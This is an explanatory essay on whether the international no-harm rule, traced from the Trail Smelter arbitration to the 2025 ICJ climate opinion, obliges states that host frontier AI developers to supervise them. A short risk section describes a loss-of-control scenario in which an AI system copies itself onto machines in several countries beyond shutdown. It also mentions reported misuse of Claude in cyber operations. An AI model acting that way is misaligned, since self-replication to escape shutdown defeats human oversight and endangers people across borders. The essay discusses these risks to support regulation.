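# Cross-Border AGI Risk and the International No-Harm Principle

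## The claim: a few countries build frontier AI and every country bears the risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Companies are trying to build it. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, work from a handful of countries, but a catastrophe caused by one of their systems could reach every country. Under international law, a state must take care that activities under its jurisdiction do not cause significant harm in other states. Lawyers call this duty the no-harm rule, the no-harm principle or the duty of prevention, and usually trace it to an arbitration between the United States and Canada that ended in 1941. People disagree about whether it applies to the development of AGI, and about whether the moral idea behind it would apply if the law did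 not.

The case for applying the no-harm principle to frontier AI starts from the claim that few states host a frontier developer, that any damage from a frontier system would spread beyond those states' borders, and that the other states exposed to that damage never agreed to the risk.

### Where the models and the chips are

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), attributes 50 notable models released in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. The organisations that released the most were OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI, all of them American except Alibaba, which is Chinese.

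"Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". The research organisation Epoch AI picks notable models by hand for their technical advances, historical significance or citations. A model counts for every country where at least one author of the paper introducing it has an affiliation. A country can therefore appear on the list without hosting a developer near the frontier. China does host such developers. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026.

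Computing power is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese figure is very uncertain. Epoch also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, and the median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. An earlier Epoch count, which measured the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The two countries account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models, according to Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's model database by country.

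A machine's location doesn't always show who is responsible for it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many of these systems remotely, so a cluster and its users may be in different countries. A state with data centers on its soil may therefore not host a frontier developer, though it may have some power over one. Computing capacity is even more concentrated in the United States when counted by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, which gives Taiwan power over the whole industry even though it is not a source of frontier models.

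### How many people live elsewhere

China has 1,412.9 million people in 2026 and the United States has 349.0 million, according to Worldometer, which republishes United Nations population figures. Their combined 1,761.9 million is 21.2% of the world total of 8,300.7 million, which comes from *All countries*, a table from the French national institute for demographic studies (INED) that also uses United Nations projections. The remaining 78.8%, some 6.5 billion people, live elsewhere.

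Other lists of host states give other results:

| Host states counted | Their population (millions) | Share of people living elsewhere | What one must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China | 1,761.9 | 78.8% | Only a developer competing for first place makes a host |
| The same, with the United Kingdom and France | 1,898.6 | 77.1% | Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris are close enough to the top |
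| All seven places on Stanford HAI's 2025 list | 1,998.1 | 75.9% | One notable model in a year is enough |
| United States, China, United Kingdom, France, India | 3,375.3 | 59.3% | India's AI industry already counts, or soon will |

Only India changes the figure much, because almost 18% of humanity lives there. Counting it as a host today is somewhat generous, since it is not among the places Stanford HAI lists for 2025. That may change in a few years, because Stanford HAI reports that more governments are pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning their own models and computing capacity, although large-scale computing and advanced development remain concentrated.

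These percentages count residents, but the no-harm rule is a duty between states. If we count states instead, India makes little difference. Of the 193 UN members, 191 are exposed on the narrowest list in the table and 188 on the list with India. The exposed states include Germany and Japan, rich US allies with some influence in Washington, as well as countries with no influence there.

### How the damage would travel

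"AI does not stop at borders and neither do its risks," UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters, according to Arab News. These risks cross borders in different ways, and the differences matter to a rule about harm that starts in one state and affects another.

Loss of control is the most direct way frontier AI could endanger other countries, because the danger begins with the developer's own system and doesn't require a hostile person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Such a system might copy itself onto rented or stolen machines in several countries. Authorities in the developer's country could then shut down the original without reaching the copies.

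Misuse depends on a decision by someone other than the developer. A model might help a person without specialist training produce a dangerous pathogen, and an infection that starts in one city travels with passengers to others. A cyber attacker can cause harm abroad without leaving home. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, a writer on African development, recounts in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* that Anthropic documented malicious actors using its model Claude in increasingly complex stages of cyber operations. He also cites a warning by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that swarms of AI agents could eventually sustain botnets (networks of hijacked computers) capable of immense damage. The person misusing the model may live in a third country or in the country that suffers the harm. The host state's part is then that a company under its jurisdiction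 made the tool available. A released model may also be impossible to recall. Stanford HAI found that unrestricted open weights, files that anyone may download, modify and pass on, were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025.

A third possibility is the collapse of systems that many countries share. If banks, hospitals and ministries in fifty countries run on the same few models and cloud providers, one fault or attack can stop them all at once. An exposed state that depends heavily on foreign AI has more to lose this way than one that uses little, though avoiding foreign AI would not protect a state from a pandemic.

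### How likely it is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, judged that the AI systems then available lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control. It also reported that experts disagreed widely about whether later systems would acquire them.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late-2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. About two-thirds still thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

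These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the answers change with the phrasing, most of the people invited did not reply, and skill at building models does not prove skill at forecasting their effects on the world. The answers also predate nearly all of the systems now in use. Still, the survey does establish that a substantial part of the profession does not regard catastrophe as fanciful. A smaller 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field helps explain the split. It found that one camp sees AI as a controllable tool and another sees it as an uncontrollable agent, and that many respondents did not know the basic concepts of AI safety research. Even Ohemeng-Boamah, who wants strong international rules, acknowledges that "apocalyptic claims remain unproven".

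Under the no-harm rule, a small chance of enormous damage can still be a serious risk. The rule is harder to apply when nobody can estimate the probability, because the care it requires rises with the risk.

### What the exposed states have agreed to

The United Nations has given the exposed states places to speak. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in 2026. Neither can stop a training run. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, argue that the few companies and countries that produce AI have so far shaped its governance too, and that many governments of the Global South negotiate with those companies from a much weaker position. Both advocate stronger accountability and took part in the Dialogue, so they represent one side of the debate.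 But Kenya and Peru have no procedure for approving or refusing the training of a frontier model in California or Hangzhou.

A government that buys AI products from abroad has hardly accepted a risk of catastrophe on behalf of its population. Its purchases, and its citizens' eager use of chatbots, show only that they want the service. If it banned every chatbot, the country would still be exposed to an engineered pandemic or a runaway system. Americans and Chinese did not vote on this risk either, but their governments have the legal power to restrain the developers.

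### The law a reader needs

A treaty, one of the two main ways states make law for one another, is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. No treaty in force limits the training of frontier models. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Customary international law binds states without a treaty. A custom becomes law when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments send condolences when a foreign head of state dies, but this is only a courtesy, because no one thinks the law requires it. Diplomats' immunity from arrest, by contrast, was customary law long before a 1961 treaty codified it. Once a custom exists, it binds every state except those that persistently objected while it was forming. States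 have had little time to develop practice around a new technology, so much depends on whether an old, general custom already covers the new activity or whether states must first develop a specific one.

A state that breaks a rule of either kind incurs state responsibility and must stop the breach and repair the damage. In 2001 the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, set out two conditions for responsibility. The conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach an obligation that the state owes. The conduct of ministries, courts and armies is attributable to the state, but a private company's conduct ordinarily is not, even if the state taxes, licenses and buys from the company. Exceptions include cases where the company exercises governmental authority under the law, where the state directs or controls the conduct, and where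 the state later adopts the conduct as its own. An accident at OpenAI or Alibaba would therefore not automatically be an act of the United States or China.

The state can still be at fault for what it failed to do. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held that the initial attack was not itself Iran's act, but that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, the court treated it as Iran's act as well. The no-harm rule makes the same distinction. It requires due diligence, which means a state must take reasonable steps to prevent harm but need not guarantee that none will occur. A claim against a host state would depend on how it supervised its developers.

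Bringing such a claim is hard because the ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. An advisory opinion avoids this obstacle, since the UN General Assembly or another authorised body puts a legal question to the court and no individual state can veto the answer. The opinion isn't binding, but governments and other courts give it considerable weight as a statement of the law. An agency's question must fall within its field. In 1996 the court refused a question about nuclear weapons from the World Health Organization for this reason, but answered a similar one from the General Assembly on the same day.

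Some lawyers hold that the no-harm rule already binds the states that host frontier developers, because it covers hazardous activities in general and needs no special treaty for each new one. Others reply that the rule does not cover AGI, because it developed around physical pollution and states have not accepted its extension to software of uncertain danger. A separate moral objection is that it is unfair for one nation to impose a grave risk on others that impose nothing comparable in return. Those who reject these arguments for restraint think host states may go ahead, citing the benefits those states expect for everyone, the rivals who would not wait, and each nation's freedom to decide what happens on its own territory.

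## The no-harm rule from the Trail Smelter award to the 2025 climate opinion

Whether the no-harm rule applies to AGI depends first on what the rule requires. Courts and governments have been working that out since the 1930s, mostly in disputes about smoke, rivers, nuclear fallout and greenhouse gases.

### The smelter at Trail

Trail, British Columbia, lies in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles north of the American border. Its smelter opened in 1896 and from 1906 belonged to a Canadian company, Consolidated Mining and Smelting. In 1925 and 1927 the company built two 409-foot stacks and began to smelt far more zinc and lead. The sulphur released rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930, according to *Trail smelter case* (1941) in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards. Each ton of sulphur makes about two tons of sulphur dioxide. The gas moved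 down the valley and injured crops and trees in Washington State.

J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, found that its fumes were doing damage, and paid some farmers. These private settlements ended after August 1928, when local people formed a protective association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the two governments had taken up the matter. A joint commission that already handled border problems assessed the damage done before 1932 at $350,000.

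In the Ottawa convention of 1935, Canada agreed to pay that sum, and the two governments created a tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman to settle the rest. The arbitrators had to decide whether the damage had continued after 1931, what Canada owed for it, whether the smelter had to stop causing damage, and what controls it had to operate under. Canada had therefore accepted responsibility before the tribunal first met, and it did not dispute the principle that a state must respect its neighbours' territory. McIntyre (2020), in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, points out that the arbitrators had little need to work out what preventive care the law requires. The award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests because the principle was not contested.

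In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000 for damage up to October 1937: $62,000 for farmland and other open land, and $16,000 for timberland. It accepted rough estimates, reasoning that a wrongdoer should not escape payment just because the damage cannot be measured exactly. It rejected the claims for livestock and for property in the town of Northport because the United States had not proved harm, and the claim for shopkeepers whose customers had become poorer because those losses were too indirect. It also rejected a claim for the violation of American sovereignty, since the only loss the United States listed under it was the cost of its own investigations.

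In 1938 the arbitrators said they knew too little to set permanent rules, so they let the smelter keep running for a trial period while scientists tracked the gas with recorders, tethered balloons and aircraft. The scientists found that in summer the gas often collected above the valley during the calm early hours and came down almost everywhere at once around nine or ten in the morning, when the sun warmed the ground. In 1941 the arbitrators used these findings to set hourly limits on sulphur, which varied with the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. For example, the company had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour if, during the growing season and with an unfavourable wind, a recorder six miles from the smelter showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two successive twenty-minute periods. If the air was also too still to disperse the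 gas, the company had to shut down completely.

The United States had proposed fixed payments whenever the gas passed a set concentration. The tribunal rejected this because it would hamper the smelter more than necessary. But it held that an indemnity would be due for any later damage, even if the smelter had followed every rule, once the two governments had arranged how to handle the claims. On this point Trail Smelter was stricter than the modern no-harm rule, under which a state that took proper care owes nothing.

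Lawyers still quote the tribunal's answer on whether the smelter had to stop causing damage. The arbitrators wrote that under international law "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its ..." in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state, or to people or property there. They limited this rule to cases "of serious consequence" in which there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

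Both limits came from American law. The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air or water pollution, so they turned to disputes between American states. When New York tried to stop New Jersey from discharging sewage into New York Bay, the Supreme Court refused because the experts disagreed about what the sewage would do. The Court required a threat of serious magnitude and clear and convincing proof before it would control one state at the request of another. That test suited Trail, where automatic recorders had measured the gas for years, but it is much less suited to harm that has not yet happened.

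The tribunal discussed one case about danger rather than damage, in which the Swiss canton of Soleure sued its neighbour Argovia over a shooting range that endangered people on Soleure's side of the boundary. The Swiss federal court stopped the shooting, then allowed it again once Argovia had planned improvements. The court found that Soleure went too far in demanding an end to all danger, and that a range near a boundary needed no more precautions than one in the interior of a canton. The idea that a neighbour may object to a risk but must accept some of it was therefore already present in 1941.

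### Mines, a mountain lake and nuclear fallout

Canada's knowledge of the fumes was never in doubt, but in the Corfu Channel case the ICJ had to decide what Albania knew. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines. In its 1949 judgment it declined to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but it allowed Britain to prove Albania's knowledge indirectly, because a state that controls the territory also controls most of the evidence. The Court found that Albania had watched the strait closely and would have noticed anyone laying a minefield there, so it should have warned the ships. The Court relied on every state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

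Lac Lanoux is a lake in the French Pyrenees whose water flows into Spain. France wanted to divert the water through a hydroelectric plant and return an equal amount to the river before the border. Spain argued that this required its consent. In 1957 an arbitral tribunal found for France. It held that a state planning such works must consult its neighbour in good faith and take reasonable account of its interests, but it found no duty to obtain the neighbour's consent, which would amount to a veto. The tribunal also noted that Spain had not clearly claimed that the works were abnormally dangerous, so the award settles less about very dangerous projects than about ordinary ones.

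Governments first stated the rule together in Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, adopted at the 1972 UN conference on the environment. Under Principle 21, states have the sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies, and the responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction, such as the high seas. The reference to areas beyond national jurisdiction was new, and it mattered a great deal for the climate fifty years later. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeated the rule and widened the sovereign right to cover a state's own "developmental" policies. Because the rule contains both a right and a responsibility, host states and exposed states can each quote it in their favor.

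In 1973, soon after Stockholm, Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to declare France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific unlawful, partly because fallout was landing on their territory. The Court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout there. France denied the Court's jurisdiction, did not appear and continued testing. In 1974 French officials announced publicly that the atmospheric tests would end after that year's series. The applicants got what they wanted only through this change in French policy. The Court held that the announcements bound France, so the dispute no longer had an object, and it dismissed the cases without deciding whether fallout without proven injury breaks the law. New Zealand returned to the Court in 1995, when France resumed testing underground, but the Court held that its 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric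 tests.

The ICJ itself first recognised the rule as law in its 1996 opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. States must ensure that the activities they control respect other states' environment and the environment of areas that belong to no state. The Court wrote that this duty is "now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment". It reached this conclusion without reviewing state practice. It added that environmental duties do not take away the right of self-defence, but that a state must weigh the environment when it judges whether a military action is necessary and proportionate.

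### The prevention articles of 2001

Much cross-border damage comes from lawful activities, such as running a chemical plant. The law of state responsibility deals with wrongful acts and barely covered such damage, so the ILC took up the problem separately in 1978. Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject from 1997 to 2006, recounts the history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, read Stockholm's Principle 21 as a balance between the freedom to act and the duty not to injure. The drafts then stalled, largely over who should pay when harm occurs, and in 1992 the Commission decided to work on prevention before compensation. It adopted nineteen articles in 2001. The General Assembly took note of them, but they bind states only where they match customary law.

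Another dispute was over how much a government must know. Quentin-Baxter's successor, Julio Barbosa, proposed that a state should answer for a dangerous activity only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. He later proposed to presume this knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary. Developing countries objected that a government may know less about a plant on its soil than the foreign company that runs it. They had in mind the Indian city of Bhopal, where gas escaped in 1984 from a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide.

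Article 1 limits the articles to activities that international law does not prohibit and that involve a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". This last phrase matters most for software. The Commission added it to keep the subject manageable, and its commentary explains that it excludes harm from monetary and social policy. For example, the articles do not apply if a central bank raises interest rates and a neighbouring economy shrinks.

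Article 2 covers harm to persons, property or the environment, whether or not the states concerned share a border. It defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The articles therefore cover an accident with one chance in a thousand of destroying a city, but not an equally unlikely accident that would kill some fish. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be "serious", so the threshold is lower than the one in Trail Smelter.

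**Article 3** contains the main duty. The state of origin, where the activity takes place, must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or at least to minimise the risk. The following articles say how, and they form a sequence:

- The state must require prior authorisation for any activity within the articles, including activities that were already under way, and must act if the operator breaks the conditions (article 6).
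- It must base the decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad (article 7).
- If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, it must notify the states likely to suffer it, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their answer before it decides (article 8).
- It must consult them if any of them asks (article 9). If they cannot agree, it may still authorise the activity, but it must take their interests into account.

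This procedure adds deadlines to the Lac Lanoux rule. Under article 11, a state that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds to believe it is in danger may request notification. If the state of origin refuses, it must provide a documented explanation, and if that does not satisfy the other state, the two must consult. During those consultations the state of origin must, on request, arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time. This temporary suspension is the closest the articles come to a power to stop an activity.

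Article 10 lists what the states concerned should weigh when they seek a fair balance of interests. They consider how great the risk is and whether anyone can prevent or repair the harm. They compare the activity's social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin with the possible harm to the other states. They also consider the cost of prevention and who is willing to share it, whether the operator could work elsewhere or by other means, and what standards the complaining state applies to similar activities at home. A state that tolerates a danger from its own factories has a weaker case against the same danger from a neighbour's. This weighing fits an earlier aim of the Commission, which Pemmaraju reports from the 1996 draft, to make it easier for states to carry on activities that mostly benefit society. Because the article offers no common measure for these factors, a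 state of origin that expects very large benefits can always cite them in its favour.

Article 14 allows the state of origin to withhold information vital to its national security, industrial secrets or intellectual property, but it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can in the circumstances. Where the dangerous technology is also a military or commercial asset, this exception could remove most of the duty to inform. The state of origin also initially decides what it can release.

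In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify the states likely to be affected without delay, by the fastest means it has, and to give them all the relevant information available. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had already led to two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Article 17 would extend the duty to notify to any hazardous activity.

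The articles do not cover harm to the global commons, such as the high seas or the atmosphere, that causes no measurable damage to any state's people, property or resources. In 1996 Barbosa considered extending the work to the commons, but this kind of harm did not fit the topic.

### Two disputes over rivers

Argentina sued Uruguay over two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between the countries. Only one of the mills went into operation. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the joint river commission before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved that the operating mill was polluting the river unlawfully. The Court declared the breach but allowed the mill to keep operating.

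The general statements in the Pulp Mills judgment had more effect than its decision on the mill. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It must pass good legislation, enforce it vigilantly, and supervise public and private operators with the same vigilance. General international law now also requires an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. Each state decides what the assessment must contain, which is a large concession because a government can formally comply with a thin study.

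In 2015 the Court decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. One concerned a road that Costa Rica had built along Nicaragua's San Juan River. The Court extended the duty to assess from industrial projects to any activity that may do significant harm across a border. A state must first find out whether its plan carries such a risk and, if it does, carry out an assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures. The Court found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building the road without an assessment, but that Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

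In 2018 the Court also awarded compensation for environmental damage for the first time, ordering Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000, including $120,000 for lost environmental goods and services. But Nicaragua had done the damage on Costa Rican territory, so the award was for trespass rather than cross-border harm.

Such findings remain rare. McIntyre observes that few disputes over shared rivers have ended with a court holding a state responsible, even though the damage usually shows quickly and its source is easy to find. He thinks this is because nobody can say in advance exactly what the duty of care requires, so governments prefer to negotiate or set up special arrangements. If the rule is hard to enforce over shared rivers, it will be harder to enforce where the source, path and size of the harm are all in dispute.

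### The climate opinions

Greenhouse gases were a difficult case for a rule about smoke crossing a border, because every country emits them, they mix in the atmosphere, and no one can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) addressed the problem in May 2024 in response to a request from a group of small island states. It treated the emissions as pollution of the marine environment under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and held states to a stringent standard of due diligence. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) addressed the customary rule, which binds every state, including those outside the climate treaties.

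The governments that took part in the proceedings disagreed about whether the no-harm rule applied to climate change. Most thought it did, because the rule is general. Others said it covers only direct harm from one country to another. The Court rejected this limit. It had stated in its 1996 opinion that the duty also protects areas beyond national control, so the duty cannot depend on harm passing directly from one state to another. A risk of significant harm can also come from small contributions by many states and by private companies under their jurisdiction, even when nobody can work out each state's share.

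The Court adopts the ITLOS test, which judges a risk by its probability or foreseeability together with its severity. As either rises, the state must take more care, and it must consider the long-term dangers of its current actions. Two international courts now back the ILC's definition of risk. But a court would still need some evidence about probability, and the opinion sets no figure for it.

The Court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" because scientists have established the risk beyond dispute, and because it is urgent and threatens all states. These reasons would not automatically apply to other dangers. A state must have laws, procedures and enforcement to regulate public and private operators. It must actively look for the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, and it must use readily available technology to reduce it. Non-binding standards, such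 as recommended technical practices, can help show what a careful state would do. Rich and capable states must do more than poor ones. The test is objective, so a state's own belief that it has done enough does not settle whether it has met the standard.

The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that this principle guides what due diligence requires of states. It agreed with a 2011 ITLOS opinion that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". So a state must respond to a plausible danger, and must respond more forcefully once the science is settled. The Court did not say how much a state must do when a danger is only plausible.

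Under the 2025 opinion of the International Court of Justice, a state can be responsible for failing to regulate a company's emissions even if the emissions themselves do not count as acts of the state. The Court mentioned fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences as conduct that may be wrongful. When several states are at fault, an injured state may bring a claim against any one of them separately. To obtain compensation, it must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. The Court rejected both the argument that such a link cannot be shown for climate damage and the argument that courts should presume one.

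*Who may complain.* The Court held that states owe the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system to the international community as a whole (an obligation *erga omnes*), because all states share an interest in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". A state that has suffered no harm may therefore still demand that a breach stop and that the wrongdoer compensate the injured states, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. The reasoning depends on there being a commons, so it is unclear whether it would also cover a danger that passes through no shared natural resource.

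The Court added a duty to cooperate. States need not conclude any particular treaty, but they must try in good faith to agree on effective collective action, and they may not present their efforts as purely voluntary and closed to outside scrutiny. The Court named no state that had broken these rules because the question before it was general.

### How the Court found the custom

The Court's use of custom has critics, including the climate-law scholar Benoit Mayer, and the opinion is vulnerable on this point. A court that finds a custom would ideally show both a general practice and *opinio juris*. For the duty of prevention, the International Court of Justice noted that the participants generally agreed the duty existed, then relied on earlier decisions: Trail Smelter, an arbitration in which Canada had already accepted responsibility; Corfu Channel, a case about naval mines; a single sentence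 in the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons; Pulp Mills; and the Costa Rica and Nicaragua cases. It used these decisions to support a duty to protect the atmosphere. The most important step was extending the duty from direct to diffuse harm. The governments before the Court were divided on that step, and the Court answered them by quoting its own case law.

In the Court's defence, a general rule does not need new proof for every new pollutant, just as the prohibition of murder does not need extending for every new poison. The basic duty also has far more state practice behind it than the opinion describes. McIntyre points to declarations, environmental agreements and a long series of river treaties in which states promise not to injure one another by pollution, and he regards the duty's customary status as beyond question. This evidence is strong for river and air pollution but much weaker for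 activities that states have never treated as pollution. For those activities, relying on past judgments and counting what governments do could lead to opposite answers.

### Creating a risk, or causing harm

The ILC argued for years about whether a state exposed to a risk could complain before any damage was done. Quentin-Baxter proposed that a failure to take preventive steps should not by itself give any other state a right of action. Barbosa dropped that sentence after objections, but he still thought the affected state could seek redress only once the failure had caused harm. According to Pemmaraju, disagreement on this point helped to delay the articles.

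Other law supports the view that a state breaches a duty of prevention only once harm occurs. Under the ILC's articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. In the Bosnian genocide case of 2007, the ICJ held that a state must act as soon as it learns of a serious risk of genocide, but is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. On this view, a state that lets a dangerous plant run without inspection has not breached a duty of prevention unless the plant causes harm.

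Under the climate opinion, by contrast, the duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if none has yet occurred. A state that does not exercise due diligence commits a wrongful act, and the Court stated in general terms that responsibility does not require damage. One passage is hard to reconcile with this, because it describes the wrongful act as conduct *causing* significant harm to the climate system in breach of a state's obligations. The most likely explanation is that the General Assembly had asked about states that had already caused such harm. The case of Costa Rica's road along the San Juan also supports the view that harm is not required, since Costa Rica broke the law without any proven harm to Nicaragua. But its breach was the failure to carry out an assessment, and a procedural failure like this is easier to prove than a general lack of care.

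Under the opinion's interpretation, a state breaches the duty by failing to take proper care against a significant risk. Neither creating the risk nor causing harm is enough on its own, so a state may host a dangerous activity if it takes that care.

| What has happened | Has the state of origin breached the duty? | What other states can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk, proper care, no harm | No | Notice and consultation where the risk calls for them |
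| Significant risk, poor care, no harm | Yes under the 2025 opinion; no if harm must come first | An end to the breach and, where appropriate, guarantees against repetition |
| Harm despite proper care | No | No reparation under this rule; the ILC's non-binding principles of 2006 favour compensation, mainly from the operator |
| Harm after poor care | Yes | An end to the breach, and reparation for losses that the breach caused |

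A state that sues before any harm has occurred must still prove that the risk is significant and that the other state has not taken adequate care, though often only the other state has the information needed to prove this. In Pulp Mills, Argentina argued that a precautionary approach should put the burden of proof on Uruguay. The Court accepted that precaution could be relevant to interpreting the treaty between them but refused to reverse the burden of proof.

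## The view that the rule already binds states that host frontier developers

If the no-harm rule covers dangerous activities in general, exposed states can rely on it now, without waiting for a treaty on AI. They would only have to show that frontier development is one of those activities. No international court has ruled on the point, so anyone who makes the case has to build it from decisions about smoke, naval mines, pulp mills and the climate. It needs four premises:

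1. Frontier development takes place on a host state's territory, or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control.
2. It carries a risk of significant harm in other states.
3. The host state knows of this risk or should know of it.
4. A state that knows or should know of such a risk owes due diligence to prevent the harm, and owes it before any harm occurs.

If all four are true, every state that hosts frontier developers, including the United States and China, already owes other states due care in supervising those developers.

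### The activity and the state

The first premise is the easiest to defend. It rests on the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), which treat territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. A laboratory in San Francisco is therefore the responsibility of the United States, whoever owns it. Where two states both have jurisdiction, each must comply with the articles, and they must act jointly where appropriate. If a company's engineers in California trained a model on machines in the Gulf, the United States and the state hosting the machines could both owe the duty.

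The developers are private companies, but this does little to help the host state, because the duty concerns how the state supervises them. The ICJ held this in Pulp Mills and again in the climate opinion. Switzerland also accepted this duty for its own industry. After a 1986 fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel sent chemicals down the Rhine, it acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical companies with due diligence.

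The International Law Commission considered attaching a list of dangerous activities to the articles but decided against it, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make the list out of date. It also thought that, outside fields such as nuclear power and space flight, the danger depends mainly on how and where someone carries out the activity. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the articles mentioning software, but it applies only when the particular activity is dangerous, so a company that trains a small model to sort post creates no duty to anyone abroad.

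### A small chance of a very large harm

The second premise is partly a factual claim about AI, and it rests on disputed evidence about loss of control, misuse and the failure of shared systems. It also depends on the legal claim that a danger that will probably never materialise can count as a risk. The authority for that claim is Article 2 of the prevention articles, which defines risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission associates such risks with "ultrahazardous" activities, whose dangers rarely materialise but are grave when they do.

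Both climate opinions support that definition. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, included "a low probability of disastrous impacts" in its definition of risk in an August 2025 resolution. That resolution also supports the definition, but it does not help in applying it to AI because it deals only with the environment of areas outside national jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

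American accident law has a comparable category of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would put frontier AI in that category. A developer whose system caused a catastrophe would then be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. The bill is a proposal, so it isn't evidence of what the law already requires. But it uses this category because of the size of the possible harm, which is also why the Commission singled out ultrahazardous activities.

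### An illustration: expected deaths outside the two main host states

About 6.5 billion people live outside the United States and China. If, for illustration, frontier development had a 1% chance of causing human extinction, the expected number of deaths abroad would be 65 million, close to the population of France. At a 0.01% chance, it would be 650,000.

Neither figure is a forecast. The 65 million in the first case is the average of a 99% chance that nobody dies in this way and a 1% chance that all 6.5 billion people do. But the arithmetic shows why a host state cannot dismiss a danger just by calling it unlikely. Governments already regulate accidents that are about as improbable and would kill far fewer people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactors to be licensed even though its benchmark for the chance of severe core damage is one in 10,000 per year.

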